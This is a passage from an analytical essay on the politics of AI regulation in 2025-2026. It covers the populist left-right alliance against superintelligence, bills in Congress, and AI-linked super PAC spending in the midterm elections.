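Effective altruists disagreed about how to respond. In the *Department of War* thread, one commenter warned that the movement had a public relations problem with half of the American political spectrum and was making it worse by celebrating Hegseth's hostility. Others thought courting Trump's supporters was futile, or that honesty mattered more. The warning was more useful for AI safety, where proposals need Republican votes, than for foreign aid, where the two sides want opposite things.

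### Weakness towards China

The administration's main policy argument is that safety rules would let China overtake the United States. This is a strong argument against a pause by American companies alone. If China is a year behind and American companies pause for two years, China takes the lead, and a Chinese system that nobody can control would be no safer than an American one. Most people who want a long pause therefore want a treaty. That September, Altman and Amodei told the United Nations Security Council that no state or company could manage the risks alone, and they supported international safeguards.

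The argument is much weaker against audits and incident reports, which would have delayed a model by weeks at most. It also fits Anthropic badly, because Amodei, whom critics call a doomer, has taken a harder line than Huang and Sacks on selling advanced chips to China. He has long wanted tighter export controls, and in January 2026 he likened selling the chips to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. A month earlier, Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chips in return for a share of the revenue. Huang and Sacks can answer that Chinese companies will be slower to develop their own chips if they depend on American ones.

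Duffy thinks the government's conduct helped China. It had not designated any Chinese AI company a supply chain risk, so American defence contractors now ran a greater legal risk by using Claude than by using a Chinese model. Seventeen former national security officials from administrations of both parties later told the appeals court that Anthropic's designation was politically motivated and could leave the government without access to advanced AI. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* lists several senior Democratic appointees among them, such as Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, so the filing is unlikely to have changed minds in the White House.

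### Keeping a distance from effective altruism

Anthropic's leaders were avoiding the effective altruism label before Hegseth used it. Scribner notes that neither Dario Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has identified as an effective altruist. In 2025 Daniela Amodei told *Wired* that she didn't identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated. She is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes Dario Amodei as a key figure in the movement's early days who now keeps his distance. Torres disagrees and calls the company "basically an EA organization".

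Both sides are partly right. Effective altruists supplied much of Anthropic's early money and many of its first employees. But the company has since raised many billions of dollars from ordinary investors, who did not buy shares to reduce existential risk. Playing down the connection is also risky, because anyone can look it up, and an official who already suspects a hidden agenda will treat the reticence as proof.

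Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It presented the new name as part of a plan to advise donors beyond Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The change did little to protect it, since journalists covering the 2026 campaign routinely gave both names and mentioned its ties to effective altruism.

The Centre for Effective Altruism has kept its name but is trying to loosen the movement's association with AI safety. Its head, Zachary Robinson, told AFP that it would be false to say that "EA is AI safety", and that global health has long received much more of the movement's money than AI has. He sees the attacks as an opportunity because people are now curious about effective altruism. He also cited attendance at its October 2026 conference in New York as a sign that the movement was recovering from the collapse of FTX.

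## Populists of both sides take up AI risk, 2025 to 2026

In September 2026, while the White House was blaming warnings about AI on effective altruists, Steve Bannon was calling for curbs on the technology. Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and one of his best-known supporters, had signed a call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025. In September he appeared on the same stage as the socialist senator Bernie Sanders. Neither man had a background in LessWrong or effective altruism, and both distrusted the technology companies before they took up the danger of superintelligence.

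### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

AI companies first lost a big vote on the right over state regulation, an issue that had little to do with extinction. In spring 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the freeze to federal broadband grants, so that a state enforcing its own AI laws could lose money. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze from the bill.

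Republican Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee offered the amendment with Democrat Maria Cantwell. Axios (2025) reports that Blackburn had agreed to a weaker freeze with Cruz and then abandoned the deal. CNN's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* (2025) reports that House Republican Marjorie Taylor Greene had threatened to vote against Trump's whole budget if the freeze stayed in. According to Cantwell's side in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, the opponents included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress.

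The vote total exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted to remove his own provision once he was certain to lose. The Republicans who had resisted the freeze wanted to stop deepfakes, protect jobs and defend states' rights, according to The Markup (2025). AI safety groups had lobbied against it for their own reasons. They learned from the vote that they had allies against the industry, but it did not show that senators feared superintelligence.

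In November Trump asked Congress to revive the proposed freeze on state AI laws in a defence bill. A bipartisan group of attorneys general from 35 states and the District of Columbia warned of "disastrous consequences", according to CNA's *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress*. Congress left the freeze out again, and in December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

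### National conservatives against transhumanism

The National Conservatism Conference is a meeting of the nationalist wing of the American right, where JD Vance made part of his reputation. Speakers on technology at earlier conferences had complained mostly about censorship and concentrated economic power, according to The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025). In September 2025 the technology speakers talked about AI, and several named transhumanism as the enemy.

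Hawley spoke on 4 September. He began with the myth of Gilgamesh, a king who finds a plant that restores youth and loses it to a serpent, and concluded that human dignity is tied to mortality. He then quoted Julian Huxley's claim, in a 1957 essay on transhumanism, that the universe is becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley focused on the words "a few of us". He argued that people who want to overcome ordinary human limits must look down on those who live within those limits, and that a world of silicon has no place for farmers and construction workers, who work with their bodies.

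Gebru and Torres had told much the same story from the left a year earlier, also including Huxley. Hawley was wrong to call transhumanism elitist by definition, because James Hughes's democratic transhumanists wanted enhancement for everyone. Whether only the rich would get it depends on prices and policy.

Most of the speech was about work. Hawley wanted to allow only humans to drive cars and trucks, enter into contracts or advise on critical medical treatment. He also wanted property rights in personal data, lawsuits against companies that misuse it, reports whenever a machine replaces a worker, and strict standards for chatbots that talk to children. He didn't mention extinction, and only one of his proposals, government inspection of the most advanced systems, would do much about a machine that escaped control.

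Other conservatives thought he had picked the wrong target. A reply in The American Conservative called transhumanism a fringe notion and dismissed as silly the idea that it was conservatism's primary enemy. WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* pointed out that Trump was entertaining technology executives on the day of the speech, with Mark Zuckerberg seated next to him.

Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, made the extinction argument at the same conference. Unlike Hawley, he already belonged to AI safety circles. He told the audience that most safety experts put the chance of superintelligence dooming humanity at 20% or more. But he had found that many people are unmoved by this, so he spent most of his time on how superintelligence would ruin education, work, marriage and religion even if everyone survived. He compared AIs that copy themselves to immigrants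 who would take every job and never assimilate. On China, he argued that two countries racing towards a cliff both gain by stopping, so neither would be tempted to cheat on a ban. This argument holds only if both governments believe superintelligence would be disastrous, because a government that thinks it can control one has good reason to cheat.

An effective altruist later asked Miller, who had done the most that week to connect the two camps, whether he really shared his listeners' fear of atheism and genetic engineering. Miller answered that he was now an agnostic, after decades as an atheist. He objected to replacing humanity with machines but was fine with modest genetic selection to make people healthier or smarter, which many in the room would have called transhumanism.

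### The religious objection

Bannon's programme *War Room* had been attacking transhumanism for years. Joe Allen, its correspondent on the subject, published *Dark Aeon* in 2023, with a foreword by Bannon. In the book, Allen treats the wish to merge people with machines as a rival religion.

The Vatican makes a more careful case in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that two of its departments issued in January 2025. The note objects that transhumanists see the body as an obstacle, whereas Christians believe that a person is body and soul together. It also warns that anyone who puts a man-made thing in God's place commits idolatry. Because the Church supports medicine, its argument about the body depends on distinguishing healing the body from trying to escape it. That distinction is clear enough for treating a broken leg or uploading a mind, but much less clear for a drug that slows ageing.

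AI safety researchers mostly fear that superintelligence will go wrong, while Hawley and Allen would object even if it went right. Suppose a company built a superintelligence that did exactly what people asked, ended ageing and offered everybody a second life as software. In 2002, Bostrom would have seen this as the future that existential risks could prevent. A Christian who accepts the Vatican's argument would see it as a very powerful temptation to stop being human, which better safety research would only bring closer.

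### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, a demand that both kinds of critic could sign. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which the preamble describes as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". The statement has drawn more than 71,000 signatures.

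Scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Prince Harry, his wife Meghan and five Nobel laureates. Signatories from American politics included Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Religious signatories included Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI, and the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. According to CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban*, the organisers were trying to appeal to Trump's movement. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that earlier arguments had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds". He had also written to the heads of the big American AI companies but did not expect them to sign.

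The two conditions let people sign for opposite reasons. Those who hope for a superintelligence can regard the prohibition as temporary, and those who never want one can count on the public to withhold its consent. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, collects statements that show the range of views. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. Moore thought creating such machines was immoral as well as dangerous. Kim objected only to racing ahead "without clear and morally informed parameters", which leaves open building a superintelligence with such parameters.

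Signing also did not commit anyone to a method of prohibiting superintelligence. An effective ban would need a legal test for it, inspectors and some arrangement with China, and the signatories had not agreed on any of these.

### Allies with different futures in mind

The institute then tried to turn the signatures into a movement. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a gathering of about 90 people at a New Orleans hotel in January 2026. Church leaders, union officials, progressive organisers and Trump supporters attended, and none of them knew who else was coming until they arrived. Joe Allen, who was there, was surprised by how fast they agreed. Even the least popular principle had the support of 94% of those present.

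*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) followed in March. It contains 33 principles, among them the October prohibition, off-switches for powerful systems, protection for children, limits on monopolies and criminal penalties for executives in the worst cases. Its preamble criticises an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. That sentence seems to have come from the Future of Life Institute rather than the conservatives, since the agenda for the New Orleans meeting, in the institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026), already includes it and names the institute as the preamble's author.

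In 2017 the institute drew up 23 principles for AI research at a conference in Asilomar, California. The endorsers included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularized the singularity. In 2026 the institute invited nobody from the industry. Emilia Javorsky, one of the institute's directors, told Nguyen that this was deliberate, because corporate interests end up dominating such meetings.

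The alliance still includes people from the older tradition. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute endorsed the declaration, as did Beatrice Erkers of the Foresight Institute, where Bostrom once presented his paper on existential risks. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies also supports it. *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes him accusing Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to supplant the human person.

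These people agree that nobody should build superintelligence now. They would probably fall out over at least three other things.

- **Human enhancement.** Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have suggested making people more intelligent as a way out of the danger once a ban is in place. Hawley's speech warned of a caste system in which genetically modified "perfect" humans rule over the rest.
- **Digital minds.** Under the declaration, companies must not design AI systems that deserve to be treated as persons. Most of the people in Bostrom's 2003 estimate of the future were minds running on computers, so a strict reading would rule nearly all of them out.
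- **How long a ban should last.** A permanent one would please Allen, but under Bostrom's original definition it could itself be an existential catastrophe.

None of this has to break the alliance soon. A ban on superintelligence in 2027 would be the same law whatever its supporters want the world to look like in 2100. The disagreement over a posthuman future becomes urgent only if someone learns to build a superintelligence safely. Many AI safety researchers have no attachment to that future, and people like Neel Nanda, who work on AI because it might kill people alive today, give up nothing by signing.

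The alliance could fail sooner for ordinary political reasons. After the 2025 conference, a sceptical rationalist predicted that many Trump supporters would be satisfied with an AI that shared their politics, and that most would change their minds if Trump told them to. The leaders, at least, have kept their positions. Allen told Nguyen that the distinction between "based" and "woke" AI had become meaningless, and Bannon demanded restrictions the day after Trump called the danger a hoax. It is harder to say whether their audiences would do the same.

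### Sanders turns to extinction

Sanders's concern about AI began with jobs. In October 2025 his Senate staff warned in a report that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. By September 2026 he was calling AI an existential threat to humanity. On 3 September he and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, five days before the resignation that set off that month's alarm. They introduced the bill later in the month.

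The bill from Sanders and Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until the government has rules for testing and oversight, according to their press release (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*). It would also immediately stop work on some other AI abilities, such as developing biochemical weapons and building new AI without human involvement, and push for international agreements.

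The bill goes further than the October statement because it has no conditions for lifting the ban and its definition is much wider. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes a summary in which the definition covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", as well as those able to dominate humans, for instance by overthrowing the government. If matching people at a few tasks is enough, the definition would cover products already on sale. If a system has to match them at everything, the definition describes artificial general intelligence, which the leading companies say they are trying to build. Either way, the bill would ban much that the October statement allows.

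Sanders has added extinction to his old argument about oligarchs. He connects the two because he sees a few executives, motivated by profit, taking the risk on everyone's behalf. Many critics in AI ethics had treated talk of extinction as a distraction from corporate power. Casar also fears both people and machines, warning of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI".

### Coxon's resignation and the Pro-Human Assembly

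Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher with a background in mathematics, left Anthropic on 8 September. He had trained new models at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic earlier that year, partly because of its reputation for safety. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reproduces posts in which he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said this was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives admit to more fear in private than in the press. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which draws on the *Wall Street Journal*, adds that he thought Anthropic's safety work was sincere. He had concluded that no company could build artificial general intelligence responsibly without government action or a joint slowdown.

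Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). His agreement is in some ways more striking than Coxon's statement, because he was staying at Anthropic and had a reason to defend it. Together, the two statements are good evidence that the warnings aren't advertising, but weaker evidence of how likely extinction is, since colleagues' forecasts are seldom independent.

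A week later, on 15 September, the Future of Life Institute held its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Nearly 300 people came to hear politicians, clergy, actors, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. WYSO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that Sanders spoke about machines escaping human control and that Bannon spoke next. "We're not doomers," Bannon said, but he opposed letting technology executives act unchecked.

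Sanders and Bannon disagreed most sharply about China. Sanders hoped that Trump and Xi Jinping would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and knowledge and to expel Chinese nationals from American laboratories. These plans are hard to combine, because a worldwide pause needs Chinese cooperation and probably foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres, and cutting China off gives Beijing little reason to admit them. Bannon could argue that a shortage of chips would make China readier to bargain, but his stated purpose was to keep the technology out of the Communist Party's hands. The two also differed on domestic policy. Texas Public Radio reports that Bannon wanted slower development and a national regulator, whereas Sanders wanted an immediate pause.

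### Two ends or a centre

Leaders in Congress responded largely along party lines. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called for "decisive congressional action immediately", while Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, told companies to slow themselves down if they wanted to, according to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, asked for a classified briefing. But the Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* notes that Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI, and Vance said that firms "building Frankenstein" should stop voluntarily.

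The bills before Congress or in preparation that month did not match the speeches. The table draws on WLRN and Hindustan Times.

| Lead sponsors | Main provision |
|---|---|
| Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI |
| Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Developers submit models to the government for testing |
| Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Audits, and power to suspend development that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
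| Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Developers keep a way to shut systems down |
| Gottheimer (Democrat), Lawler (Republican) | Federal guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents |
| Thune and Cruz (Republicans), Klobuchar (Democrat) | Government may ask a court to block a model's release |

The ban was the only bill whose lead sponsors all came from one side. A speaker from Bannon's wing of the right supported it, but no senator from that wing did, and Hawley, the wing's closest ally in the Senate, sponsored a testing bill instead. The other bills had bipartisan pairs of sponsors, who included moderates such as Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler and party leaders such as John Thune. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that on 15 September Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their bill.

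Of the two coalitions, the one for prohibition is mainly an alliance of the left and right ends of the political spectrum. Mullen and Rice signed the October statement, but the people driving the movement think the centre of both parties has sold out to the industry. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *The Only Thing Capable of Uniting Bernie and Bannon* (2026) explains the alliance by the rule that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. The Democratic centre gave them some reason for suspicion. The day before the Assembly, Obama, Kamala Harris and Nancy Pelosi endorsed Project Blueprint, an effort to rebuild the party's ties with technology companies. According to Hindustan Times, its backer, the investor Ron Conway, had also supported a super PAC that fights AI regulation.

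The coalition for audits and binding standards is centrist in that it draws support from both left and right, though its members may not hold centrist opinions. AI safety organisations belong to both this coalition and the populist one. The day after its Assembly, the Future of Life Institute joined other safety groups, the progressive group Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies in a letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). They asked for mandatory standards, independent evaluations and freedom for states to go further, but not for a ban.

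In Britain the cause attracted establishment politicians. ControlAI, a campaign group in London, spent much of 2025 briefing members of Parliament. By December more than 100 MPs, peers and members of the devolved legislatures had backed its call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. In their statement, they described superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. The supporters included Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister.

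Part of the difference is that British campaigners asked for regulation, which is easier for a former minister to support than prohibition and which Labour had promised in its 2024 manifesto. British supporters also didn't have to defy a leader who had made fast AI development a test of patriotism. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration alongside Bannon, so the same campaigners have worked with former ministers in Britain and populists in the United States.

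## Campaign money and the 2026 midterm elections

Supporters of binding AI standards needed votes from both parties, so in 2026 their wealthiest backers financed Public First, a network with one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. On 3 November, most of the Democrats the network supported won, but most of the Republicans lost.

### Two networks with the same design

Public First's leaders are Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. According to Citation Needed's *Public First*, Carson runs Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, and Stewart runs Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans. A third super PAC passes money to both. The network also includes Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

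Anthropic has given the nonprofit $40 million, and Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to the super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using the company's money on elections. Yet between April and June the nonprofit sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Both reports can be true, because other donors may have paid for the campaigns. In April Carson said the nonprofit had more than $50 million in hand, and Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) could trace only $20 million of its income, all from Anthropic. But a gift reserved for lobbying frees a nonprofit's other money for elections, so the condition makes less practical difference than it seems to. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent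 about who’s funding them* criticised the secrecy about those other donors.

Public First was a response to Leading the Future, a network that launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave another $25 million. The network wants light federal rules that would override state laws on AI. Like Public First, it has an arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Sledge traces the method to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to reward friends in both parties and punish critics.

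A network set up to support both parties may still favor one. By July, according to Citation Needed, Leading the Future had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans and $7.2 million supporting Democrats, but it had also spent $8 million attacking Democrats and nothing attacking Republicans. Public First leaned Democratic in the spring. Its Democratic group, Jobs and Democracy, received about $13 million from the rest of the network in the second quarter, while its Republican group, Defending Our Values, ended the quarter with less than $315,000.

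Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, made less effort to look neutral. Two Democratic operatives founded Guardrails Alliance in June 2026, and Arizona Capitol Times (2026) lists union members and AI safety researchers among its backers. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. Both groups attack candidates they consider too close to the AI industry. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) distinguishes them from the AI safety movement and calls them "AI Populists" because they object mainly to who controls AI. The overlap in donors makes this distinction less clear, since a safety researcher at an AI company could give to both Public First and Guardrails Alliance.

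### Alex Bores and the Manhattan primary

The most expensive fight was over a Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety requirements for developers of advanced AI. Leading the Future made him its first target and spent more than $8 million against him, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

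*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a higher total because it includes the other groups that favoured safety rules, which brings spending on Bores's side to $19 million. AI super PACs nationwide had spent a little over $50 million by then, more than half of it on a single Democratic primary.

Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised much the same AI policy as Bores. In his victory speech he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." Leading the Future had spent $8 million to defeat Bores, but the winner also supported AI regulation. Public First had spent nearly twice as much in support of Bores.

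Leading the Future's spending may still deter other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to them. A legislator in another state might conclude from Bores's defeat that writing an AI bill is dangerous. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation, drew the opposite lesson. He says in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Months earlier, Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* had also reported that the attack helped Bores stand out in a crowded field. But the $19 million that followed must have helped too, and Lasher had $10 million from the former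 mayor Michael Bloomberg. Nobody can tell from one race how many votes each of these factors changed.

OpenAI employees protested the attack so strongly that Brockman withdrew a second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, also distanced himself from it in October.

The primary risked making Public First look partisan, because about a quarter of its spending in the whole election went to one Democrat from Manhattan. In July its nonprofit announced $15 million for a dozen Republican members of Congress it considered friendly to AI safety.

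### Spending and results

Published totals for the election differ because they count different things. Gage uses federal filings up to 6 November, which show $44.4 million from the groups that favour safety rules, including the two populist ones, and $27.9 million from the industry's side. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker's total of $79 million across 68 seats. The highest figures are in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), a syndicated Bloomberg story that gives more than $63 million for the Public First network, by its own account, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future.

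Federal filings omit spending on races for governor and probably miss much of the advertising by nonprofits, so the Bloomberg figures are the better measure of the networks' spending. The safety side spent more by both measures, although Axios had found in July that safety groups were far behind the industry in fundraising. Leading the Future had announced $140 million in commitments, but it finished the election with just over $20 million unspent.

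Leading the Future had a higher win rate than Public First. Of the 48 candidates for Congress it backed, 41 had won when Bloomberg counted, with two races still undecided. Public First won 10 of 17. But Leading the Future had put most of its general-election money into safe seats, where its candidates would have won without help. Gage lists three competitive general-election races that it entered, and it lost all three.

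The table shows how the candidates in the most closely watched contests did in November. It leaves out Leading the Future's safe seats.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Public First supported | Foushee, Rutinel, Poindexter, Brooks and Wiener won | Ricketts won; De La Cruz, Marques, Singer and Mealer lost |
| Leading the Future supported | Moskowitz won | Graham, Flint and Buckhout lost |
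| Guardrails Alliance or Tomorrow Together opposed | Gomez lost | Husted, Marshall, Ciscomani, Barrett, Van Orden, Bresnahan, Flint, Feely and Buckhout lost |

Without considering AI money, guessing that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for 20 of these 22 people. The exceptions are Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska, and Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles.

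The most informative contest was in Florida's 25th district, where the usual pairing of party and policy was reversed. Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer, while Leading the Future had spent more than $300,000 on the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, in the primaries. Moskowitz won, which suggests that voters were not punishing candidates for taking the industry's money.

Some of Public First's winners matter more than their number suggests, because few members of Congress know AI legislation as well. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, will represent San Francisco, and Manny Rutinel, who was behind Colorado's AI law, took a seat from the Republicans. Several of the industry's winners have not promised it much. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's top beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. After the network spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds,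 the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, he endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose. Public First's nonprofit had also run advertisements for Donalds.

### Why the wave hides the effect of the money

Democrats took both houses of Congress. On the morning after the vote, Franzen (2026) reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that more than two dozen House districts and at least seven Republican Senate seats had changed hands. Two days later, the count of House seats that Democrats had flipped was above 40. Democrats won Senate races in Kansas, where they had last won one in 1932, and in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

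In a year like that, any group that attacks Republicans in close races will look effective. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together have a combined record of 11 defeats for 11 targets, but both opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the record covers ten people, nine of them Republicans. If the nine Republicans' races had been independent coin tosses, the chance of all nine losing would have been 1 in 512. But a national swing moves close races in the same direction, so they were more like one coin toss than nine. Gage, who reports the record, also warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the wave.

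Gomez is better evidence, since a swing against Republicans cannot explain why a Democrat lost. Curi (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* that Guardrails Alliance had included him in a $1.2 million round of advertising that also covered two Republicans. But his opponent, Angela Gonzales-Torres, is a democratic socialist, and Los Angeles Democrats may have had other reasons to want a new and more left-wing representative.

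The wave also makes it unfair to blame Public First's strategy for the defeats of the Republicans it backed. The two big networks had largely stopped spending by the autumn. Sledge calculated in late October that they had put $50.7 million into primaries, and that only 5% of direct spending by AI groups had gone to contested general-election races. Public First helped Republicans win nominations in the spring, and voters who had probably never seen its advertisements rejected them in November. Its managers could not have known in March that Republicans would lose so many seats. Had the party kept the House, Republican allies would have been far more useful than Democratic ones.

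Money's influence is easier to see in primaries, where voters can't choose by party. By July, according to CNBC, Public First had supported candidates in 11 races, and all but Bores had won. Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates, of whom 25 had won, with two contests still to come. Both networks backed many incumbents, who usually win primaries anyway. The race where money is most likely to have made a difference was in North Carolina, where Representative Valerie Foushee narrowly beat a progressive challenger, Nida Allam, after Jobs and Democracy, on the AI safety side, spent more than $1.6 million supporting Foushee. She co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI.

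The South Carolina result is harder to interpret. According to press reports, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, most of it in the last weeks, although the federal filings Gage used show only $3.2 million. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won. Carson concluded that supporting data centres can't help a candidate. That may be true, but Democrats were winning in unlikely places all over the country, and Andrews also campaigned on protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools.

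Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes outside local races and ballot measures. The local measures are the clearest result because people voted directly on data centres rather than for a candidate or party. Early reports had voters siding against the industry in 40 of 41 measures, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, later put the count at 44 of 45. The sample is lopsided, though. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules.

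The Blaze's *Don't be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026) cites Kovacevich's finding that Democratic candidates for governor who didn't support data centre bans did better than those who did. Kovacevich represents technology companies, and candidates in conservative states may avoid such bans for reasons that also help them win. But the finding is still some evidence against the view that Democrats won because they attacked the industry.

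### The dispute over partisanship

The campaign intensified a disagreement among supporters of AI regulation about how harmful it is for one party to adopt the cause.

Anton Leicht, a policy commentator who worries about clumsy popular campaigns, thinks the movement has tied itself to too few allies. In *The Flood*, he expects employees of AI companies to become very rich when those companies go public, and to spend much of the money on politics. At present they could give it to only a handful of organisations, nearly all of which use the same tactics. He fears that giving large sums to so few groups would provoke opponents and fail to reach politicians in both parties. He also fears that the 2028 presidential primaries will pull both parties towards "vulgar populism".

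Leicht's main example is the draft Great American AI Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan presented in the House. It would have turned the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce and given more money to the government's AI standards centre. In return, the industry would have got what it most wanted, a federal override of many state laws. Safety groups could reasonably have accepted or rejected that trade. The most prominent of them rejected it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan, one of which ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht says the campaign never mentioned what the draft would do for safety.

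Leicht thinks the groups were making two bets. They expected growing public concern to lead to a better bill later. They also wanted to keep the alliance that had defeated the freeze on state AI laws in 2025. That alliance ranges from trade unions to Trump's supporters and would never accept an override in exchange for narrow safety rules. He considers both bets defensible, but is bothered that nobody else was in a position to bet the other way, and that a politician may now expect an attack ad for proposing a new idea.

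The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, is much less worried about partisanship. He agrees that it would be bad if the right became more hostile to AI safety, but argues that partisan pressure doesn't cause this when the issue is popular. Trump retreated on tariffs and on the federal crackdown in Minneapolis while Democrats were attacking him for both. When Bernie Sanders opposed Flock, a company that makes licence-plate cameras, many right-wing commenters said they disliked Sanders but agreed with him. On this view, politicians improve their image by adopting a popular cause and don't damage the cause by doing so. Lovely adds that Trump may be the only person who could order a pause by himself, and that reaching him requires audiences so large that most are partisan.

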